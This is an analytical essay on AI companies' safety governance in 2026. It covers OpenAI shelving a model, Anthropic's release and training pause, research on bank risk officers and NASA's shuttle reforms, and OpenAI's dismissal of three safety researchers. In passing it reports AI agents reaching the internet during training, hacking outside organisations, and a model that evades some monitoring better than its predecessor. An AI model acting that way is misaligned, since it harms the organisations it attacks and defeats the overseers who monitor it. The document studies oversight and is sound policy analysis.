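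Jain's explanation makes this the clearest case of a safety lead's concerns matching the company's decision. It doesn't establish that she made the decision, or what would have happened had the executives disagreed with her. They also had other reasons to be careful. Eight days earlier, an OpenAI agent had found a way onto the internet during training. On the day of the halt, according to KTVU, the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but the tactics resembled those of OpenAI agents it had observed.

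About seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. If this was a repaired version of the shelved model, the researchers' warning gave OpenAI time to fix it. If OpenAI was already preparing it as a separate model, the delay set the company back less than it appeared to. OpenAI was still willing to accept some faults, since the new model was worse than its predecessor at resisting some jailbreaks and better at evading some monitoring.

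### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

Amodei announced several restrictions on 30 November 2026, and news reports sometimes conflated them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, while Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes them as a delay to training. Eadicicco distinguishes the two, which best fits the wording of Amodei's essay. The table lists the measures separately.

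| Measure | Length | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | Until classifiers against misuse improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Limits on employees' use of one frontier model | Temporary, with no period stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Later start to training the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better alignment, and better protection against theft |
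| Wait before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable | 14 days, as an experiment | To slow the process by which AI improves its successors |

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found its classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Someone must have tested them, presumably the safeguards staff. This finding is the closest thing to recorded safety advice in this case. Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, had also promised new steps on safety and security in the 5 November statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He evidently knew that changes were coming, but he may have been describing other people's decisions.

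Anthropic's financial commitments put it under heavy pressure to sell new products. The company listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, Ortutay reports. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus, puts the company's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion and its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. At that rate, revenue would take more than 27 years to equal the obligations, though the comparison is rough because revenue was growing very fast and the payments fall due over years.

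Amodei described the later start to training as a proactive decision that no particular incident had triggered. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before the announcement, in a prospectus filed on 26 October. The company reported a delay of "more than a month" to the training of a new model and listed it among the risks to investors, because safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The disclosure is useful evidence because a company can face legal consequences for a false statement in a prospectus.

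The threshold for AI-accelerated research doesn't explain the later start either. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November with a warning, quoted by Zinner, that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it had already delayed training by then. Its policy did not require a pause in any case.

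Just before Anthropic's share offering, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI and reviewed by an editor. In practice, this meant the extra safety work that comes with meeting the policy's threshold, not a halt.

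The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, issued a statement the same day condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build its own successors. The signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The statement also called for limits on the company's political influence. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's own, and Amodei might answer that a company can believe both. But if it does, it has a strong financial reason to continue the work it warns about.

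*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters made similar demands outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the shares began trading. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The decision to delay training came before all this, though the criticism may well have affected how Amodei presented it.

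Nolan reports that, besides changing dates, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. This may matter more to a safety lead than the pause, because the reassigned staff can keep working on safety after training resumes.

The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 7% when the market opened. Tech Trenches points out that the stock was joining major share indexes that day, which obliges some funds to buy it. So the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the pause.

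The pause may also have delayed progress less than the headline figure suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that starting the training run six weeks late would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Research continues in the meantime, so Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks his figure is slightly too low. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how AI speeds up research, but the argument that starting the run late causes little delay overall doesn't depend on exact numbers.

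Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has really held back. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, ten days before the listing, so the products that mattered most to the share offering were already on sale. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as outside evaluators now working at Anthropic. One of them could answer part of Tech Trenches' complaint by checking the training computers' logs and publishing what it finds.

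Neither CyberScoop nor Nolan mentions the RSO. The chief executive visibly made the decision, and he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

### Advice compared with outcome

The next table sets what the public knows about the safety staff's wishes beside what each company did.

| Case | What safety staff wanted | What the company did | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
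| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | The promised computing power | Refused many requests | Leike and unnamed insiders |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More time for tests | Launched on the planned date | Unnamed employees |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Attention to behaviour that felt off | Launched, then withdrew the update | OpenAI, after the failure |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Not known | Delayed general access for about four months | Anthropic and its chief executive |
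| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | A remedy for unauthorised behaviour | Shelved the planned release | OpenAI's head of safety systems |
| Anthropic's pause, 2026 | Not known, apart from a finding that classifiers were too weak | Paused releases and delayed training | Anthropic's chief executive |

The public knows much more about what safety staff wanted in the cases they lost than in the cases they won. Employees who lose an argument may resign or talk to a reporter and explain what they had asked for. When a company chooses caution, an executive usually announces the decision and has no particular reason to mention who first suggested it. Outsiders can match a warning from safety staff to a decision in only one of the three successes, the GPT-6.1 case, and even there they can't read the warning.

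### Two explanations for the caution of 2026

One explanation is that safety leads gained power. In 2025 OpenAI promised that a fault in a model's behaviour could block its launch, and in 2026 it shelved a model whose behaviour worried its researchers. Anthropic moved engineers from building models to making them safe, and one of its founders spoke publicly as a leader of its safety work. Companies that regarded their safety staff as a nuisance would be unlikely to do these things.

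But their formal powers did not grow. In February Anthropic dropped the commitment that would have given its RSO the clearest grounds for refusal. In July OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research executive, and it reportedly disbanded the Preparedness team soon afterwards. Both companies still slowed down more often in the months that followed, which suggests that formal authority was not the main cause.

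The other explanation is that outside events and the executives' own fears were the main causes. According to KTVU's timeline, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between 21 July and 18 September that their models had hacked other organisations. Google admitted to break-ins from May only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. An executive who had dismissed warnings about such behaviour in the spring would have found them much harder to dismiss by the autumn.

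Legal exposure is a less convincing explanation for the delays. California sued OpenAI in November, after the company had shelved GPT-6.1, so the lawsuit can't have prompted that decision, though fear of one might have. The law on share offerings helps explain why Anthropic told investors about its training delay, but not why it delayed the training, since a company can satisfy securities law by disclosing that it is taking a large risk.

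The executives' fears have better support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei writes that "over the last few months" he had become convinced of the need to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. That fits the order of events at Anthropic, where the training delay followed within about six weeks.

The part of this explanation that relies on public incidents doesn't fit Mythos, because Anthropic began holding the model back in February, five months before the first disclosure in KTVU's timeline. The company must have acted on what it had learned about the model, possibly from its safety staff.

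This makes the two explanations hard to separate. Executives learn about dangers largely from the people who test the models. A safety lead who privately persuades the chief executive has a great deal of influence, but outsiders see only that the chief executive is worried. At Anthropic, the safety posts have gone to co-founders whom Amodei has known for years, so informal persuasion could easily matter more there than any right of approval.

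Competition may also have played a part. OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to get ahead of Google. Anthropic had a lead of several months when it held back Mythos, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company with a lead can delay a release and still be first, while one that is level with its rivals may lose customers each week it waits. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the rest of the field, so a company can't count on gaining time for caution by racing into the lead.

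Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious. The evidence supports a similar view of both companies. Safety staff probably had more influence in 2026 than in 2024, but mainly because events had made their warnings more credible and executives more receptive. They don't seem to have gained secure power to stop a launch that the leadership still wanted. None of the cases involves a safety lead preventing a launch that a chief executive publicly wanted.

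A clearer test of a safety lead's authority would be whether they could still get a delay after a year in which no model had broken into anything, with a rival about to launch something better. A lead whose influence depended on executives' recent memory of a disaster might not get one.

### Advice that leaves no record

Six cases can't show how often safety staff win. These are the disputes that became public, and nobody knows how many others there were.

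Suppose two companies each receive 40 serious warnings from their safety staff in a year. Executives at the first follow 36 of them, and executives at the second follow 12. Each company announces three of the warnings it followed, and one warning it overruled leaks to the press. Outsiders see three successes and one failure at both companies, although the first follows 90% of its safety advice and the second 30%. They don't hear about the other overruled warnings, three at the first company and 27 at the second.

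The public record could make safety staff look stronger than they are, but it could also make them look weaker, because some of their successes go unreported. If an engineer fixes a fault on the day a safety lead mentions it, the launch goes ahead on time and there is nothing to announce. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI committee that can demand a delay, won't say whether it has ever done so.

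Advice that staff never give is the hardest to count. A tester who expects a refusal may not ask for another month of testing, so even a complete archive of recommendations would contain no disagreement. In May 2024, a tester at OpenAI who had already been invited to the GPT-4o launch party might reasonably have decided that asking was pointless.

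## Whether it matters to whom the safety lead reports

A safety lead may not ask for a delay if they expect a refusal, and whether they expect one depends partly on who would receive the request. A boss usually sets the lead's budget and pay, hears bad news first and can remove them from the job. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems now reports to a research executive. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify whom the responsible scaling officer reports to.

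There are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison, so the best evidence on reporting lines comes from banks and NASA. Interviews with responsible-AI staff at technology companies add some detail about the daily work.

### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a safety lead's. Traders and executives can earn bonuses from investments that do well in most years and very badly in a few, and the risk officer is supposed to limit the damage in the bad years. The crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit many banks at once, so researchers could compare how they fared.

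Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each company on six points. Four were about the risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its independent members had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

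The main outcome was tail risk, meaning the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Companies that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk during it. A score one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between two companies, went with tail risk about 10.6% lower. If one company's shares fell by an average of 10% on its worst days, the shares of a similar company with the higher score would have fallen by about 9%. Higher-scoring companies also had fewer bad loans. These differences are useful, but having a strong risk officer clearly wasn't enough to make a bank safe.

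By 2008 all of the companies had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so the title alone no longer distinguished one from another. Yet in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at fewer than half of them. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, the committee's quality accounted for most of the lower tail risk in the crisis.

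Their score doesn't include the reporting line, which Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They had data on 372 American banks but could establish reporting lines for only 85, most of them large. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of the 85 and to the chief executive at six.

From July 2007 to December 2008, shares in the seven banks whose risk officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than shares in otherwise similar banks. Shares in the six whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its share value, so $100 of shares in an otherwise average bank would have shrunk to about $98 if the risk officer reported to the board, and to about $46 if the officer reported to the chief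 executive.

An effect that large is reason for suspicion, because with only seven banks in a group, one whose shares did 70 points better than expected for some unrelated reason would raise the group's average by ten points. The comparison with the other 72 banks is also odd. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. If seniority helps, banks with a risk officer under the chief executive should have done better than the other 72, but they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives wanted growth and neglected risk, but this doesn't explain why a more junior position would be safer. Perhaps banks that were already taking large risks were more likely to appoint a prominent officer under the chief executive.

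Formal structures alone did little. Whether the risk officer was among the top executives made no clear difference to share returns. Having a risk committee was associated with lower returns, but each extra meeting was associated with higher ones. The two effects cancelled out at six or seven meetings a year, and the average committee met about four times.

### Careful banks and powerful risk officers

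Both studies leave the cause uncertain. A careful bank may give its risk officer more power and also make fewer dangerous loans, so the officer's power could be associated with smaller losses without causing them.

Suppose ten careful banks each lose 10% in a crisis and ten bold ones each lose 40%, regardless of whom their risk officers report to. If the officers report to the board at eight careful banks and two bold ones, those ten banks lose 16% on average and the other ten lose 34%. Reporting to the board appears to reduce losses by 18 percentage points, even though it has no effect on them.

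Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had lower risk management scores in the following years and improved no more than other banks. If banks adjusted their risk management to their experience, those banks should have improved most. Their failure to do so suggests that attitudes to risk are fairly fixed and may explain a good part of the results.

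Two further tests support a real effect. When the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in culture, a higher score still went with lower tail risk. The result also held when they predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, since one company's attitude to risk can't have caused changes at the others. But companies of similar size may have faced the same pressures, including a major banking law passed in 1999. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk officers restrain risk-taking and that changing attitudes also affect both the score and risk-taking, but they concede that the two effects are very hard to separate.

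Aebi and colleagues had no comparable way to test for causation, so their study is the weaker of the two, although it bears most directly on reporting lines. Strong risk management probably reduced losses somewhat. It is plausible that reporting to the board helped, but 13 banks are too few to establish that.

### What the directors want to hear

Direct access to a board does little to help a safety lead if the directors prefer the risk. In some of Aebi and colleagues' estimates, banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, did worse in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suspect that these boards had pushed for higher shareholder returns, which brought more risk. Hau and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, report the opposite for Germany, where banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller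 losses. Both findings could be right, because a director who understands finance is better at spotting both dangerous investments and profitable gambles.

Who can dismiss the safety lead may matter more than whom the lead reports to. A circular from Switzerland's financial regulator makes a bank's governing body responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer, so the officer can work with the chief executive every day without depending on the chief executive to keep the job. OpenAI's published rules give no such protection to its Safety Advisory Group, nor do Anthropic's to its responsible scaling officer.

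### Safety staff and the space shuttle

A piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* during its launch in January 2003 and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing taken in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, reported that August and blamed NASA's organisation and culture as well as the foam. The safety staff who worked on the shuttle got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, which weakened them as independent advisers. They attended the meetings about the foam but were largely passive.

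After the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a head of safety who reported to the head of the agency, and NASA did so. But by 2003 that official mainly set policy and gave advice, and didn't direct the safety staff on the shuttle programme. An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake by giving its safety lead a seat at board meetings while the product teams continue to pay and promote the people who run the safety tests.

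The inquiry recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. It also recommended creating an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Headquarters would fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA opened an independent engineering and safety centre later in 2003, and over the next few years it gave engineering and safety officials a separate route for taking disagreements to the administrator, who heads the agency. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both declared themselves "no-go" for the next shuttle launch, because more foam might come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station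 if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle returned safely.

The reform had produced a recorded objection from two senior officials, not a veto, and the head of the agency had to overrule it in his own name. Outsiders know less than this about any disputed launch at an AI developer. Having to overrule an objection this way probably makes an executive think harder about the decision.

It is difficult to judge whether the new structure made the shuttle safer. All 22 flights after the accident landed safely, but NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit. Even at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

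### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Two interview studies cover people who tried to change technology products from inside the company. Both describe the industry before frontier developers set up preparedness teams, and the interviewees worked mostly on fairness, privacy and transparency, so the studies are best treated as historical evidence.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable for the problems, that staff had the wrong incentives, and that decision-makers acted only under outside pressure. When the researchers discussed their early findings at a workshop, participants wanted people at several levels of a company to be able to veto a product. They also wanted better communication between levels and coordination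 between critics inside and outside the company.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they were glad to help. But the ethics staff lacked support from leadership, which left them without the authority or resources to get their recommendations adopted.

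They described three obstacles. Power in their companies centred on product launches, so a concern that might delay one could go unaddressed. Companies rewarded staff for measurable results, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on because, with little formal authority, they had to persuade colleagues one at a time. A reorganisation could undo months of that work.

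Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", a term from organisational research for a gap between a company's policies, what its staff do and the outcomes. In one form, staff follow the policy faithfully but the outcome barely changes. For example, a developer could complete every review in its safety framework and still release the same models on the same dates as it would have without them.

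Both studies rely on small groups of people who chose to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the people with the worst stories may have been the least free to tell them. Neither study can show how often ethics staff failed, or whether those with a more senior boss did better.

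Rakova and colleagues discuss an older finding that vague privacy law gave companies' privacy specialists more autonomy and power, because companies had to rely on the specialists' judgement about what the law required. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer may benefit in the same way from interpreting an imprecise policy, wherever the post sits in the hierarchy.

There is much less research of this kind on frontier developers. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues reported little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks, as opposed to testing particular models and safeguards. Most of what outsiders know about what happens inside them comes from people who have left. In his account of OpenAI, David Robinson complains, as people did in the interviews, about the rush from one launch to the next, and OpenAI has also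 repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. But a head of preparedness has more money, more public attention and a written framework, none of which most of the earlier ethics staff could count on.

### How far banks resemble AI developers

When a bank makes bad loans, its shareholders lose money, so its directors have a selfish reason to listen to the risk officer. But the harm from an AI developer's worst accidents could fall mostly on people other than its shareholders. Suppose a launch would earn the company $1 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of damage, of which the company would pay a tenth. The expected cost to the company is $200 million, so a board that considers only shareholders should approve the launch, even though the expected cost to everyone is $2 billion, twice what the launch would earn.

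Banks also pass some losses on to the public, so the contrast is only partial. Ellul and Yerramilli point out that deposit insurance and the expectation of government rescues give a bank's lenders less reason to restrain it. But the bank studies mostly measured share prices and profits, and a bank could do well on both while exposing the public to danger. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a board will protect outsiders.

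The value of board access depends heavily on the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee must put safety before money, so it would be the right audience for a safety lead's warning. Alphabet's directors might treat the same warning from Google DeepMind's staff mainly as a matter of lawsuits and reputation.

The other large difference between banks and AI developers is how well they can measure risk. A bank knows how many of its borrowers have defaulted and how its share price moved yesterday. Schuett notes that dangerous abilities in AI models can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and that the risks are inherently hard to assess. But banks' measures were less reliable than they looked. One explanation for the crisis is that managers judged risk from past experience and neglected events that seemed very unlikely.

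Poor measurements of AI risk probably make an independent reporting line both more valuable and harder to use. A safety lead's warning often rests on judgement, and a superior can soften it by changing a few words in a summary, so it matters that the directors hear it first-hand. But directors will find it easier to dismiss a warning without a firm number.

In both industries, the benefits of managing risk are hard to see in quiet years. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk management had higher share returns during the financial crisis but not at other times, and Aebi and colleagues warn that a powerful risk officer may reduce a bank's performance in normal markets. A chief executive who judges a safety lead on the past year's results may therefore see only the drawbacks.

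### Research executive, chief executive or board

None of this evidence comes from testing the three positions at an AI developer. The table shows what each body of work suggests would happen there.

| Safety lead's position | Bank studies | *Columbia* inquiry | Interview studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a research executive | Not tested; low standing went with somewhat larger losses | Staff who depend on a programme for money judge it poorly | Willing colleagues, but launch dates and metrics usually win |
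| Under the chief executive | Higher standing helped, but the six banks with this line did badly | The top official hears objections and can overrule them | More authority, if the chief executive supports the work |
| Direct access to the board | The seven banks with this line did best | Not enough unless the lead also controls staff and money | Little effect on everyday product decisions |

The strongest of these arguments is the one against putting the safety lead entirely under a research executive. The *Columbia* inquiry describes almost the same arrangement, and the interviews suggest that friendly engineers don't make up for a lack of authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's interim head of safety systems, is in roughly this position because her superior, Mia Glaese, also runs research.

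Reporting to the chief executive makes it easier for a safety lead to get engineers and computing power, but it is worse when the chief executive wants the launch. The poor results of six banks aren't enough to rule out this arrangement. A chief executive who is worried about the technology may be the most useful boss a safety lead could have, but the lead would then depend on one person's views, and a successor might not share them.

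Direct access to the board helps a safety lead most with the few decisions large enough to reach it. Directors won't decide which tests to run this week or who gets the next batch of chips. A lead who reports only to the board may also hear about problems late, since engineers tend to confide in people they work beside.

A company can divide a boss's powers. Jain's teams could stay next to the researchers, with Glaese directing their daily work, while the Safety and Security Committee set their budget, had to approve any decision to remove Jain, and met her alone several times a year. Glaese would lose some control over her own department and might well object. But the engineers would keep their working relationships, and OpenAI would lose little by trying it.

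## Whether safety leads and their staff can say what they think

Requiring a board committee to approve the removal of OpenAI's head of safety systems would protect only that person. The first people to notice a fault in a model are often researchers several levels below, whose managers can dismiss them much more easily. Their advice is worth little if they could lose their jobs for giving it or for repeating it outside the company.

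### Pressures on a safety lead

Safety leads receive much of their pay in shares, which the company usually hands over in instalments. Suppose a company promises a new lead $6 million in shares, a third each year. Resigning after the first year would cost the lead $4 million. The lead would keep the other $2 million, but those shares might lose value if the lead then said publicly that the company's models were dangerous. Without consciously selling their silence, most people in that position would find it easier to believe that a problem could wait until the next release.

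A lead who criticises a launch in public usually can't describe the test that caused the concern, because the test, the result and sometimes the model are secret. The lead can then give only a general warning, which the company can answer with a general assurance. Revealing the test may breach a contract and, if the details show how to defeat a safeguard, help an attacker.

Loyalty also keeps people quiet. If a head of alignment resigns in protest, the researchers lose the person who gets them computing power, and the chief executive may choose a more agreeable successor. Staying silent to keep influence can be the right decision. But the same reasoning can justify silence every year, since there is always a later launch when the influence might matter more.

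Safety leads may also have to defend in public a launch they argued against in private. A lead might ask for three more weeks of testing, then sign off a reassuring system card a week later. Cabinet ministers work in much the same way, which lets them argue honestly in private. But if a lead would defend a release whether or not they had opposed it, outsiders can't tell from the defence what the lead thought of it.

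Until recently, ordinary researchers at OpenAI had more freedom to say what they thought. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Tomek Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni wrote, while working there, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

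OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, co-written with Wang and others, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. They wanted developers to keep this reasoning readable because it helps people see why a model acts as it does. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing models that would reason for longer and write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for developers to avoid such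 designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In that role he also dealt with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the records. They communicated partly through OpenAI's messaging system and partly through Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages after a set time. Inside the company, Korbak complained that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property.

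On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. OpenAI nevertheless began looking for a leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Some of the researchers' Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

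Korbak, Balesni and Wang give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it complained that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had ignored her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

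On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source and said they had worked within the company's norms at the time. They added that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while that work was under way. They urged the company to honour its promise of embedded assessors, keep its models open to monitoring, support open discussion with outside researchers and set clear rules on how employees could work with outside safety organisations.

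OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and agreed with their recommendations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It later told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it did not object to Wang's email access in itself, which makes her dismissal harder to understand.

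*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them, and set a deadline of 13 November for a reply. No reply appears to have been made public.

### What the evidence supports

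Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni, who believes the company punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three were outspoken, but that is weaker evidence of retaliation than it first appears, because an investigation that starts with Greenblatt's contacts doesn't choose people at random. In an invented example, a company has 5,000 employees, 20 of them outspoken critics. If it dismissed three employees at random, the chance of all three being critics would be about one in 18 million. If it chose the three at random from 30 employees who regularly spoke to outside safety researchers, and those 30 included all 20 critics, the chance would be about 28%.

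OpenAI's silence about the details is also ambiguous. An employer has legal and other good reasons not to publish a former employee's misconduct. Those reasons don't explain why, according to all three employees, OpenAI never told them in writing which information they had mishandled.

Disappearing messages destroy evidence that an investigator would need, including evidence that might clear somebody. Korbak answers that such messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal reports that a man accused of bugging the company's meeting rooms had been arrested a few weeks earlier. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

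The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wishes the firings were only the result of a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. I find that explanation at least as plausible as a plan to silence critics. But nothing public rules out that the researchers committed a serious breach OpenAI hasn't described.

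Open discussion suffers whichever explanation is true. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to stop talking to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

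When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR employee-like access, it gave its staff a clearer rule. It told them to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers likely to leak. But OpenAI's written rules for its embedded assessors limit whom the assessors can talk to, and thezvi thinks the dismissals could make employees even more guarded.

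Safety leaders were on both sides of this dispute. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety was in the meeting where Korbak learned that the company no longer trusted him. The company's research leaders publicly defended the dismissals in a note. A safety leader could take the company's side without hypocrisy, because secrecy is part of safety work. A stolen model or a leaked design could end up with a developer that takes fewer precautions.

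The conflict will probably get worse as security tightens. Anthropic's automated research threshold requires closer monitoring, including comprehensive logs of AI development. AI would search these logs for problems including "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or artificial. The searches that help catch a thief could also identify an employee who has been collecting evidence for a regulator.

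A company could reduce the danger by having someone outside the safety staff's chain of command review such cases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, could examine the evidence before the company dismissed anyone who had formally raised a safety concern in the previous year. Some employees would abuse this by filing a concern when they expected to lose their jobs for other reasons. But the committee would only check the evidence, so the review would delay a well-supported dismissal by a few days.

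### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic lets staff report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, so a complaint about the responsible scaling officer needn't go only to that officer. The company then has to investigate promptly, take proportionate action if the report is right, and document both the report and its findings. It also promises to protect whoever made the report from retaliation.

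The board's quarterly updates include reports that the investigators didn't substantiate. This is a good rule because if staff filed eight reports about one team in a year and managers rejected them all, directors who were told only about confirmed breaches would see no sign of a problem. When a report is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

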